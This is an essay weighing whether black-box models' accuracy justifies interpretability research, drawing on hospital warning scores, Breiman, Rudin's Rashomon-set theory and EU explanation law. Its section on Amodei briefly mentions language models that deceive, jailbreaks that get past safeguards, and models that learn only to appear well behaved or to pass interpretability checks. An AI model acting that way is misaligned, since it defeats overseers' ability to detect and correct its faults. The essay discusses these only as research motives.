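# Do the accuracy gains of black-box models justify research into interpreting them?

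## Accuracy, black boxes and interpretation: the background

Machine learning uses computers to fit predictive models to data. Some models are short enough for a person to read, such as a table of points or a few yes-or-no questions. Others contain thousands or billions of fitted numbers, so a person can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them. These models are called black boxes, as are simpler models whose owners keep their workings secret. Black-box models often predict better than readable ones, and researchers disagree about whether this justifies funding research into explaining them.

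Hospitals face a small version of this question when they choose an early warning score, a number meant to show that a patient on an ordinary ward may soon get much worse. Britain's National Health Service uses the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can calculate by hand. eCART, a commercial model, combines many decision trees and uses dozens more entries from the electronic patient record than NEWS does. The Epic Deterioration Index is a proprietary score from Epic, whose record software covered 48% of American acute-care hospital beds in 2022. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared these and three other scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of those stays, the patient died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care. The table gives the results at a high alarm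 level, set so that the three scores raise false alarms about equally often on single observations. AUC, defined below, measures how well a score ranks patients by risk.

| Score | AUC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 7 or more | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 8 hours |
| eCART, 97 or more | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 11 hours |
| Epic index, 54 or more | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 | 1 hour |

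eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS while flagging 4,809 fewer stays, which is an advantage most hospitals would want. The Epic index, equally closed to the ward staff, did worse than the pencil score. Two of the study's authors, Edelson and Churpek, hold a patent on eCART that pays royalties. There is also a difficulty in reading the eCART result as a victory for complexity. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs, the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, appear in none of the other scores. Some of its lead may therefore come from better information, and the study included no readable model built on the same inputs. The accuracy gain, in the sense that matters here, is the difference in error between the best black-box model and the best interpretable model for the same task. The Yale comparison leaves that quantity open.

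### Prediction, error and AUC

A flexible enough model can memorise the cases it learned from, so a good score on those cases is weak evidence that it will predict new ones well. Analysts therefore fit a model on one part of the data, the training set, and judge it on a separate part, the test set. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalled a project from the 1970s to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. The team had seven years of records, fitted its equations to the first five and tested them on the last two. The project failed because the false alarm rate was too high, which the team could not have learned from the first five years alone. When data are scarce, analysts use cross-validation. They hold out, say, a tenth of the cases, fit the model on the rest and measure its error on the held-out cases, then repeat with other splits and average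 the errors.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is the share of new cases that the model gets wrong. Formally, it is the expected loss E[L(y, f(x))], where y is the actual outcome, f(x) is the prediction from inputs x, and the loss L is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expectation is over new cases from the same source as the old ones, so a low test error doesn't guarantee a low error at a different hospital or in a different decade.

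The error rate is misleading when the outcome is rare. Only 4.6% of the Yale stays involved a deterioration, so a rule that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of just 4.6%. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Given one patient who is about to deteriorate and one who is not, eCART ranks the first higher about 90 times in 100, and NEWS about 83 times. A hospital still has to decide what score should trigger an alarm, and for that it needs counts like those in the table. About 27 of every 100 stays that eCART flagged involved a deterioration, against 22 for NEWS.

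### What different models look like to a reader

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. One of Breiman's examples is y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce its predictions and see how far each input moves them. Logistic regression, the usual version for yes-or-no outcomes, turns the same kind of sum into a probability. But a linear model can only represent straight-line effects. For example, breathing too slowly and too fast are both dangerous, and no single multiplier on breathing rate can express that.

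A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives a prediction at the end of each path. In the late 1970s Breiman used one to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and presented it to the state's judges, who could read it without statistical training. One question separated out cases from District N, which took longer. On the way out, Breiman heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

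A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the straight lines of the linear model with curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. The constant b is a starting level, and each f is a curve that converts one input's value into a contribution. The link function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where the contributions can be added. For probabilities, g is usually the logarithm of the odds. A reader can print the whole model on a few sheets of paper, with one graph per input. Some GAMs also include a few terms for pairs of inputs. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used GAM, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

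NEWS has the same additive form, but with steps instead of smooth curves. The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives the chart for the revised version, NEWS2. A breathing rate of 12 to 20 a minute scores 0, a rate of 21 to 24 scores 2, and a rate of 8 or less or 25 or more scores 3. An alert patient would score 7 in total with a breathing rate of 22 (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 95% on ordinary air (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 115 (2) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1). At that level, the College's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) recommends an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. A doctor who doubts the total can see which measurements produced it and take the pulse again. The drawback of adding separate scores is that a pulse of 115 adds two points whatever the temperature, although the combination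 might matter more than either sign alone.

A neural network has no such table. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same. Printing every weight would not reveal the effect of the pulse, because that effect runs through every unit and changes with the other inputs. Large collections of trees pose a similar problem. In a random forest, a hundred or so trees, each grown with some randomness, vote on the answer, and the vote is hard to read even though each tree is easy to read. eCART is a gradient-boosted model, a closely related type in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it.

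### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. The points on the NEWS chart, for example, are the calculation itself, so they cannot misdescribe it. A post-hoc explanation is a description of a black-box model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It can misdescribe the model even when the model's prediction about the patient is correct. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes.

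Some explanations concern a single prediction, such as why the model flagged a particular patient. Feature attribution methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, give each input a share of that prediction. Other explanations concern the whole model, such as which inputs it relies on across all patients. Breiman measured this for random forests by taking cases that a tree had not learned from, shuffling the values of one variable among them, running them through the tree again and recording how much the error rose. If the error hardly changes, the forest was making little use of that variable. A GAM provides both kinds of explanation, since its curves describe the whole model and a patient's position on each curve explains the single prediction.

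Shuffling and attribution work from a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out the computations inside a neural network from its weights and its activations, which are the values its units take as it processes an input.

### How the dispute arose

Breiman's 2001 paper "The Two Cultures" divided statisticians into those who assume a simple process behind the data and estimate its parameters, and those who treat the process as unknown and look for whatever predicts it best. He put 98% of the profession in the first group and himself in the second. His evidence included a comparison of single decision trees with random forests. The forests cut test error from 12.4% to 3.4% on letter recognition and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and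 A+ for prediction. He concluded that accuracy generally requires complexity, and named the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better.

His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", which he illustrated with records of 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of held-out cases, and its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 were important. But a regression on those two alone misclassified 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. The forest's error was 12.3%. Shuffling identified variables 12 and 17 as important, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%. He concluded that the more accurate model also gave more reliable information. The example is small, and the statistician Brad Efron, in a published comment, was less sure what "important"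 meant in it. When he and a colleague had resampled the same data, variable 19 had come up as important about as often as 12 or 17.

The diabetes result in the tree-and-forest comparison doesn't fit the dilemma well, because the forest's error, 24.2%, was barely lower than the single tree's, 25.3%. Diabetes prediction is a noisy problem, meaning the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, so no model can be nearly perfect. A clear picture of a letter, by contrast, has one right answer. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the dilemma generally disappears on noisy problems. She starts from another observation in the 2001 paper, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear model, and many of the resulting equations can come within 1% of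 the best. All the models of a given class that predict about equally well on a data set make up its Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories of one event.

David Cox, another statistician who commented on the paper, accepted that a black box may be the better choice when the future resembles the data, as in short-term flood forecasting. But he added that much prediction is not like that. Forecasting how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays, for example, requires some understanding of the underlying process.

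By 2013 the same tension had become a question of safety. In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser summarised what he was careful to call a common view rather than a consensus. On this view, testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, while a system open to inspection allows further checks, but many of the most useful methods are among the least transparent. It seemed to follow that society should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones clearer. Muehlhauser also raised two doubts. A system of 200 logical rules may be easy to inspect, but one of 100,000 may not be, and some apparent transparency may belong to the interface through which people look at a system. The first doubt also applies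 to trees and GAMs, whose readable form helps only while the model stays small.

Large public funding followed from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which formulated an explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha motivated the plan with a graph that placed deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, with decision trees at the opposite corner. They called the graph "notional", and it contained no measurements. Eleven teams pursued three strategies: changing neural networks so that they learn features people can recognise, learning more structured models that are readable in themselves, and probing a black box from outside to infer a readable approximation of it. The programme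 thus funded both explaining black boxes and replacing them. It also planned experiments in which people would do a task with full, partial or no explanations, on the assumption that an explanation's value depends on how much it helps the user.

### The argument and three answers to it

The accuracy of black-box models justifies research into interpreting them only if four things are true:

1. The gain is real: the best black-box model predicts better on unseen data than the best interpretable one.
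2. People will use the black box because of that gain.
3. They lose something of value by not understanding it.
4. Research can recover what they lose.

A model can be widely used without being the most accurate. Edelson and colleagues describe the Epic index as the most widely available of the AI warning scores and note that Epic gives hospitals incentives to use its algorithms, yet the index ranked patients less well than NEWS. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study in which hospitals used the index to trigger automatic calls to an emergency team, and these calls were associated with fewer inpatient deaths. There may be good reasons to study a model that so many wards rely on, but superior accuracy is not one of them. *Multicenter Impact of a Real Time Early Warning System on Mortality*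 fits the argument from accuracy better, because the hospitals in that study compared six warning scores on past records and then installed eCART.

Whether people need to understand a model depends on the task. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* argues that the need arises when accuracy doesn't measure everything people want. A lender wants few defaults and must also not discriminate, but a model trained only to predict defaults doesn't take discrimination into account. This gap hardly matters for film recommendations, or for software that reads addresses on envelopes, which engineers have studied for years. Efron also used the address example in 2001, noting that the post office is content with any method that reads the handwriting correctly, while the doctor who collected the hepatitis data also wanted to understand the disease.

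An explanation can recover the loss only if it is faithful and someone can use it. An attribution that highlights the wrong inputs gives the doctor a false reason for the prediction, and an accurate one doesn't help the patient if nobody can act on it.

People who favor explaining the accurate model accept all four premises. They think eCART should be installed because it catches 1,473 more cases, and that research should be funded because ward staff can't see why it raises an alarm.

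Those who would replace black-box models deny that the accuracy gain is real for a large class of tasks, especially noisy problems with tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as medical records or loan applications). They agree that not understanding a model is a drawback, but doubt that post-hoc explanations make up for it. They would want the hospital to fit a GAM to eCART's own inputs, including the 24-hour trends, before buying anything.

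Those who would test the model without explaining it accept the accuracy gain and expect people to use the model. They dispute the last two premises. They think people want to understand a model mostly to be assured that it works, and that trials and monitoring provide this assurance more reliably than explanations do. They would have a hospital turn eCART on in some wards and not in others, and count the deaths and false alarms in each group.

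## The case for research into explaining accurate black boxes

People who want to fund explanation research argue that anyone with a prediction problem will sooner or later use whatever predicts best, and that complaints about opacity will slow this but not stop it. They base this on what users already do. The hospitals that compared six warning scores on past records went on to install eCART. In 2001 Breiman reported that some major drug companies were using random forests to find out which genes mattered, and that their statisticians did not mind the black-box appearance.

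High accuracy on past data doesn't show that a model is right for the right reasons. Suppose a warning score relies heavily on whether a doctor has ordered a blood lactate test. Doctors order that test when a patient already worries them, so the score would do well on past records, including any test set from the same hospital. On the ward, it would mostly reflect what doctors already suspected. If the hospital then began testing every patient, the order would no longer help identify the sicker ones, and the score would become less accurate. Someone who knew what the score relied on could have foreseen both problems. Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, raised the problem of changing conditions in a comment on Breiman's paper, and Breiman's remedy was to use data from the new setting. That works only after the new setting has produced some data, and by then the model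 may already have made mistakes there.

The next step is that understanding becomes more valuable as use spreads. Economists call two goods complements when having more of one makes the other worth more, and the claim is that accuracy and understanding are related in this way. A rough formula for the benefit of the research is

N × p × h × q

Here N is the number of decisions the model guides, p is the chance that it has a fault that ordinary testing missed, h is the average harm per decision from such a fault, and q is the chance that the research finds the fault in time to fix it. With invented values of 1 in 10 for p, £2 for h and 1 in 4 for q, the research is worth £50 if the model guides a thousand decisions and £500,000 if it guides ten million. Studying the model costs about the same in both cases.

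Greater accuracy could also weaken this argument, since a better model may have fewer faults to find. That depends on whether use grows faster than the faults shrink. For example, a model with half its predecessor's error rate but ten times as many users still makes five times as many mistakes.

People also may not always use the more accurate model. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and gives no reasons, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time and can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate over the tool, though they offer no data for this. Breiman's biostatistician friends told him much the same about doctors. If they are right, there is another reason to do the research, because explanations would lead hospitals to use more accurate models that they now turn down. But by this argument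 the research is worth no more than the gain in accuracy, so a tiny gain would justify very little research.

### Breiman's accuracy-first argument

This section has so far treated explanation as a safeguard for people who will use a black-box model anyway. Breiman's advice to put accuracy first rested on the stronger claim that more accurate models also give better information about the process behind the data.

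Breiman first warns that conclusions drawn from any fitted model are about the model, and hold for nature only if the model behaves as nature does. The obvious check is to compare what the model predicts from, say, a patient's measurements with what happened to that patient. Many statisticians relied instead on goodness-of-fit tests, which look for signs that the data depart from an assumed form. Breiman doubted that these tests could detect much. When he simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme.

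Breiman applied this principle to the hepatitis records. Of the 155 patients, 32 died, so a rule that predicts survival for everyone has an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, with an error of 17.4%, makes about five fewer mistakes than that rule, and the forest, with an error of 12.3%, makes about thirteen fewer. Breiman suggested that the regression picked out the wrong variables because it had extracted so little information from the data. An analyst who never measured the regression's predictive accuracy would have had no warning of this.

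Breiman gave two further examples. In a data set of 345 liver patients, the forest's measure of similarity between cases split those with severe malfunction into two groups, one with high scores on three blood tests and one with low scores. He thought a standard regression could not have revealed this. However, the forest misclassified 28% of patients, so by his own standard the two groups should be treated with some caution. In a lymphoma data set with only 81 samples, a forest estimated the importance of each of 4,682 genes without anyone having to shorten the list first.

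When Efron objected to complex models, Breiman replied that science moves from simple to complex. Physicists accept that general relativity is harder to understand than Newton's equations and get what information they can out of it. I think this comparison is too favorable to random forests.

 Physicists can write general relativity down and derive its consequences, which nobody can do with the votes of a hundred trees.

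*Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) describes Breiman's advice as a reversal of the usual order, in which analysts start with a readable model and modify it to improve accuracy. According to the paper, later work in this spirit has rapidly improved understanding of random forests and of how to learn from them reliably.

Some of the evidence against the stronger claim comes from Breiman's own paper. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights each time. It reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data. High accuracy can therefore rule out bad accounts of a process without picking out the true one. Averaging over many models, as a forest does, makes the picture more stable, but a stable picture can still be wrong. In the hepatitis data, variables 12 and 17 were so highly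 correlated that each could stand in for the other, so no amount of predictive success would show which of them, if either, affects survival. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (2021) notes that people can misread causality into any predictive model, simple or complex. Breiman's argument gives sound reason to distrust explanations of inaccurate models, but much weaker reason to trust explanations of accurate ones.

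### Amodei's case for language models

Breiman's examples were mostly small tables of data, where a readable model might compete with a black box. No readable model competes on language, and even Rudin, who argues for replacing black boxes on noisy problems, accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate language and vision. The accuracy gain is therefore easiest to defend for language models, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

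A language model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from code written line by line, and its developers cannot say precisely why it chooses one word over another. Amodei argues that many of the risks people worry about follow from this. Developers cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Deception is the hardest case, because a deceptive model cannot be trusted to answer questions about it truthfully. Developers also have to discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, by trial and error. Some banks and operators of safety-critical systems do not use the models because they cannot put limits on the errors. Opacity also makes it hard to establish how dangerous the models are, which Amodei suggests is one reason the argument over AI risk has become so polarised.

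He wants a tool like a medical scan that would check a finished model for faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He compares it to a test set. A model trained to behave well may learn only to appear well behaved. Examining its internal computations gives developers an independent check, provided they don't also train the model to pass that check.

By the time of the essay, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. A feature is a combination of artificial neurons that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

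He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, reliable diagnosis would come at least three years after the systems for which it was most needed. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal at the time, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

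Because of this gap, Amodei asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, though he named no sum, and urged academics, independent researchers and especially neuroscientists to join the work. He wanted governments to require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but thought it too early to make the scans themselves compulsory. He also supported export controls on chips to China, partly because a lead of one or two years might give researchers time to finish. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since Amodei said it would try to use interpretability to win business in industries where customers value explanations.

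The essay makes a strong case that understanding black-box models would be valuable. To argue that researchers can achieve this, it relies mainly on recent progress, along with an early exercise in which teams used interpretability and other tools to look for a planted fault.

### Legal duties to explain

Some organisations must give reasons whether or not they find explanations useful. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right doesn't apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of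 view and contest the decision.

Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, so it was unclear how much a company had to disclose. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that, despite the refusal, showed very good credit standing.

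The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or a list of every step. It also can't withhold an explanation because its system is complex. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The agency also had to explain why the result it had sent her differed from the one behind the refusal.

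The judgment suggests that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have altered the result. A post-hoc method can do this for any model, however complex. The lender runs the application again with, say, a different address and reports whether the answer changes. Since the real model produces both answers, the comparison is accurate for the change tested. But several different changes might reverse the same refusal, and the lender chooses which to mention. Feature attribution is riskier because it can misdescribe the model. The duty is to explain what the company actually did with the data, so a wrong attribution would seem not to satisfy it, however plausible it looked. A lender using a readable model would still have to explain its formula in plain words.

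Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. Someone seriously affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk AI system can ask the organisation that used it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, with one exception, and applies even when a person makes the final decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the listed uses. A post-hoc method could help explain the system's part, but the main elements of the decision may depend on what an official or manager did with the model's output. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* adds that an organisation that buys its system can explain it only if the vendor supplies enough information.

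The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and did not amend Article 86, so the right formally applies now. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems this way until 2 December 2027. It also exempts most systems already in use by that date unless their design changes significantly. This probably means that few people can use Article 86 before December 2027, and that someone denied credit after that on the basis of an older, unchanged model may have only the GDPR to rely on.

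These laws create a demand for explanations that has little to do with accuracy. The Austrian customer would have had the same right if the agency's model had predicted badly. The duty to explain supports the argument from accuracy only where the most accurate model is a black box, since a lender that wants to use that model must then find a way to explain it. Even then, as Ramachandram and colleagues note, few regulations define a sufficient explanation or how to measure one, so researchers have no fixed legal standard to meet.

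### Where the argument fails

If a readable model is as accurate as a black box, there is no accuracy gain to justify research into explaining the black box. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' typed notes and records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression, so a grant to explain the boosted model would have produced an uncertain account of a model nobody needed. The power company's engineers could also discuss the regression with her team, and their comments helped to correct the data and refine the problem.

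After using the forest to identify variable 12 as important in the hepatitis data, Breiman tried a logistic regression on that variable alone. Its error was 15.7%, compared with 17.4% for the regression on all 19 variables. A forest using only variable 12, whose predictions could be drawn as one curve, had an error of 14.3%, about three patients in 155 worse than the full forest. These error rates may be slightly too low because he chose the variable using the same patients. But explaining the black box led him to a readable model that was nearly as accurate, so such research can be useful even if nobody uses the black box itself.

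The other weakness is that a need for understanding doesn't show that research can meet it, because some opacity isn't a technical problem. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), distinguishes opacity caused by technical complexity from opacity caused by deliberate secrecy or by a lack of expertise among the people affected. His main example is nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Better methods for explaining models would not have revealed what the company withheld about the tool. It fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court in March 2026 ordered it to produce policies, training materials and records of its internal AI review board.

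Where the obstacle really is complexity, the case for the research depends on q, the chance that it finds a fault in time. Amodei himself wrote that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Rapid deployment raises N, and more powerful systems may raise h, but neither is evidence about q. Supporters can reply that when enough is at stake, even a small chance of success is worth paying for. That is correct, but the same argument applies to clinical trials, monitoring and building readable models, which compete for the same money.

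## The case for building interpretable models instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks research money should go to interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age, debt or blood pressure, simple methods usually predict about as well as complex ones. If she is right, a court or lender could use a simple model and would not need to pay someone to explain a black box. By then she had worked on healthcare, criminal justice, power supply and credit, and had not found a high-stakes decision that required a black box. Her 2025 essay on Breiman summarised a mathematical explanation of why simple models can predict about as well as complex ones. In an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said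 she had turned to proofs because experimental results had not convinced people.

### When an explanation agrees with the model

Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that reproduces most of a black box's predictions. If the second model always agreed with the first, a lender could use it to make decisions and discard the black box. So if the lender still needs the black box, the explanation must be wrong for some applicants. An explanation that agrees with the black box on nine applicants in ten misdescribes the decision for the tenth.

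When a simpler model is used to explain a black box, comparing their outputs shows where they differ. It is harder to notice when the two models produce the same output in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model, found that race mattered in the approximation even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems not to be linear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data. Race may have mattered in the approximation only because it compensated for nonlinear effects of age and criminal history that a linear model cannot represent.

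This argument works against explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, but not against narrower statements. The statement "This model never uses your address" can be exactly true of a black box, even though it isn't enough to decide loan applications. Rerunning an application with one input changed can also give accurate information about the model without replacing it. Rudin objects that partial explanations often leave out what matters. For example, a map of the pixels that led a network to classify a photograph as a husky can look almost the same as the map for classifying that photograph as a flute.

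### How noise can produce simple models

Rudin's reason for expecting a good readable model to exist starts from the Rashomon set, which has a formal definition:

R(F, ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

F is the class of models being considered, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the expected error of model f on new cases, f* is the model in F with the lowest expected error, and ε is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong on 27% of cases and ε is 0.01, every model in F with an error of 28% or less belongs to the Rashomon set. Researchers can't observe the error on all future cases, so they use the error on the training data. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

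*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps that lead from noisy outcomes to simple models. The first is that noise makes a model's losses more variable. On a yes-or-no question, a model with error rate e has a loss of 1 with probability e and a loss of 0 otherwise, so the variance of its loss is e(1 − e). If chance events flip each outcome with probability ρ, the error rate rises to e + ρ(1 − 2e), which is closer to one half, where the variance is highest. For example, a model that is wrong on 10% of cases has a variance of 0.09. If chance flips a fifth of the outcomes, the error rate rises to 26% and the variance to 0.192.

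The same arithmetic shows that noise shrinks the gap between any two models' error rates to 1 − 2ρ times its original size. With a fifth of outcomes flipped, a gap of 1.5 percentage points becomes 0.9, so a model that was just outside a one-point tolerance now falls within it. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to 12 data sets, the number of decision trees in the Rashomon set rose on average.

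The second step is that training error becomes a poorer guide to error on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the Rashomon set satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ))

Here L̂(f) is the error on the training data, n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of models in the set and σ² is the largest variance of the loss among them. With 1,000 training cases, 10,000 models and a δ of 0.05, the true error can exceed the training error by up to 5.5 percentage points if σ² is 0.09, and by up to 7.7 points if σ² is 0.192.

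In the third step, the analyst uses cross-validation, sees that a complex model does well on the cases it learned from but worse on other cases, and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. Semenova and colleagues simulated this choice on four data sets and found that cross-validation selected shallower trees as they added noise.

Finally, simpler classes contain a larger share of good models. Adding a layer of questions to decision trees creates far more bad trees than good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved that the share of good trees, called the Rashomon ratio, falls with depth if every leaf of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong and some inputs are of little use. They also calculated the ratio for trees and linear models on 19 data sets, and it fell as the models became more complex.

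*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives a geometric argument for why a large set of good models should contain one simple enough to read. Each model is a point on an imaginary map, and models with similar predictions are close together. The good models fill a region of the map, while the simple models are scattered across the whole map. Semenova and colleagues assume that every good model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the good region is large enough to hold a circle of radius δ, there is a simple model within δ of the circle's centre. That model is inside the circle, so it is also good. A region with room for four such circles that don't overlap contains at least four good simple models.

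The 2019 paper also gives figures for an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample from a class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the models in the class are good, a sample of 526 is enough to be 99% sure that the best simple model on the training data comes close to the best model in the class. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must be 5,156.

### What the theory needs

A large set of nearly optimal models, called a Rashomon set, may still contain no simple, readable model, because simple models are not a random sample of all models. The proof therefore requires every good complex model to have a simple model close to it. It also requires the loss to change smoothly, so that a model close to a good one is nearly as good. Semenova and colleagues accept that most of these conditions are hard to check on real data, and that nobody can measure the true Rashomon set because it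 depends on future cases. According to the 2023 paper, the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes an easy rule of thumb for judging the size of the Rashomon set indirectly. The analyst runs several very different algorithms on the same data. If they all do about equally well, the set is probably large, and a readable model is worth searching for. If one complex method does far better than the others, the search is less promising.

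The amount of data matters as well as the noise. In the example above, increasing the training cases from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the possible gap between true and training error from 7.7 points to 0.7. A lender with millions of records can therefore justify a more complex model than a hospital with a few hundred patients, even if the outcomes are equally noisy. If the tolerance ε is 0.01, a readable model that is one percentage point less accurate counts as "about equally good", but it makes 100,000 more mistakes over ten million decisions. The theory gives a reason to look for a readable model, but someone still has to measure how much less accurate it is.

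*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) also concludes from the theory that explaining a black box is harder than replacing it. Noise limits how accurately any model can predict loan defaults, and a simple replacement only has to match the best accuracy anyone can reach. But the black box always gives the same application the same answer, so its outputs contain no noise, and a simple model that explains it has to reproduce every quirk, including those that don't improve accuracy.

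### Manholes, arrests and loans

Rudin came to favor interpretable models through her work on New York's manholes. She told AIhub that her first attempt with a black box was a disaster because it recommended repairs that made no sense. When the data was held constant, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but correcting the data with the engineers' help brought much larger improvements. *Report cards for manholes*, by Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, describes a tool that gave experts a profile of each manhole and helped the team remove outliers and inputs that only appeared to be predictive. Con Edison, the power company, had asked for a ranking that was intuitive as well as accurate. In a blind test, the top 2% of the ranking contained 11% of the manholes that had recently had a fire or explosion, more than five times what chance would give. This still left most of the events unpredicted,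 as one would expect on a noisy problem.

The project shows that a readable model is useful during development. It is weaker evidence about which model to use afterwards, since a black box could also have learned from the corrected data. Rudin reports that the most accurate models the team found were sparse, meaning they used few inputs. An explained black box might have exposed some of the same errors. Rudin has acknowledged this possibility in another case, in which a neural network that read chest x-rays had been relying on the word "portable" printed on some of them. She wrote that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem.

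Her second case compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in under a minute. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's false positive and false negative rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

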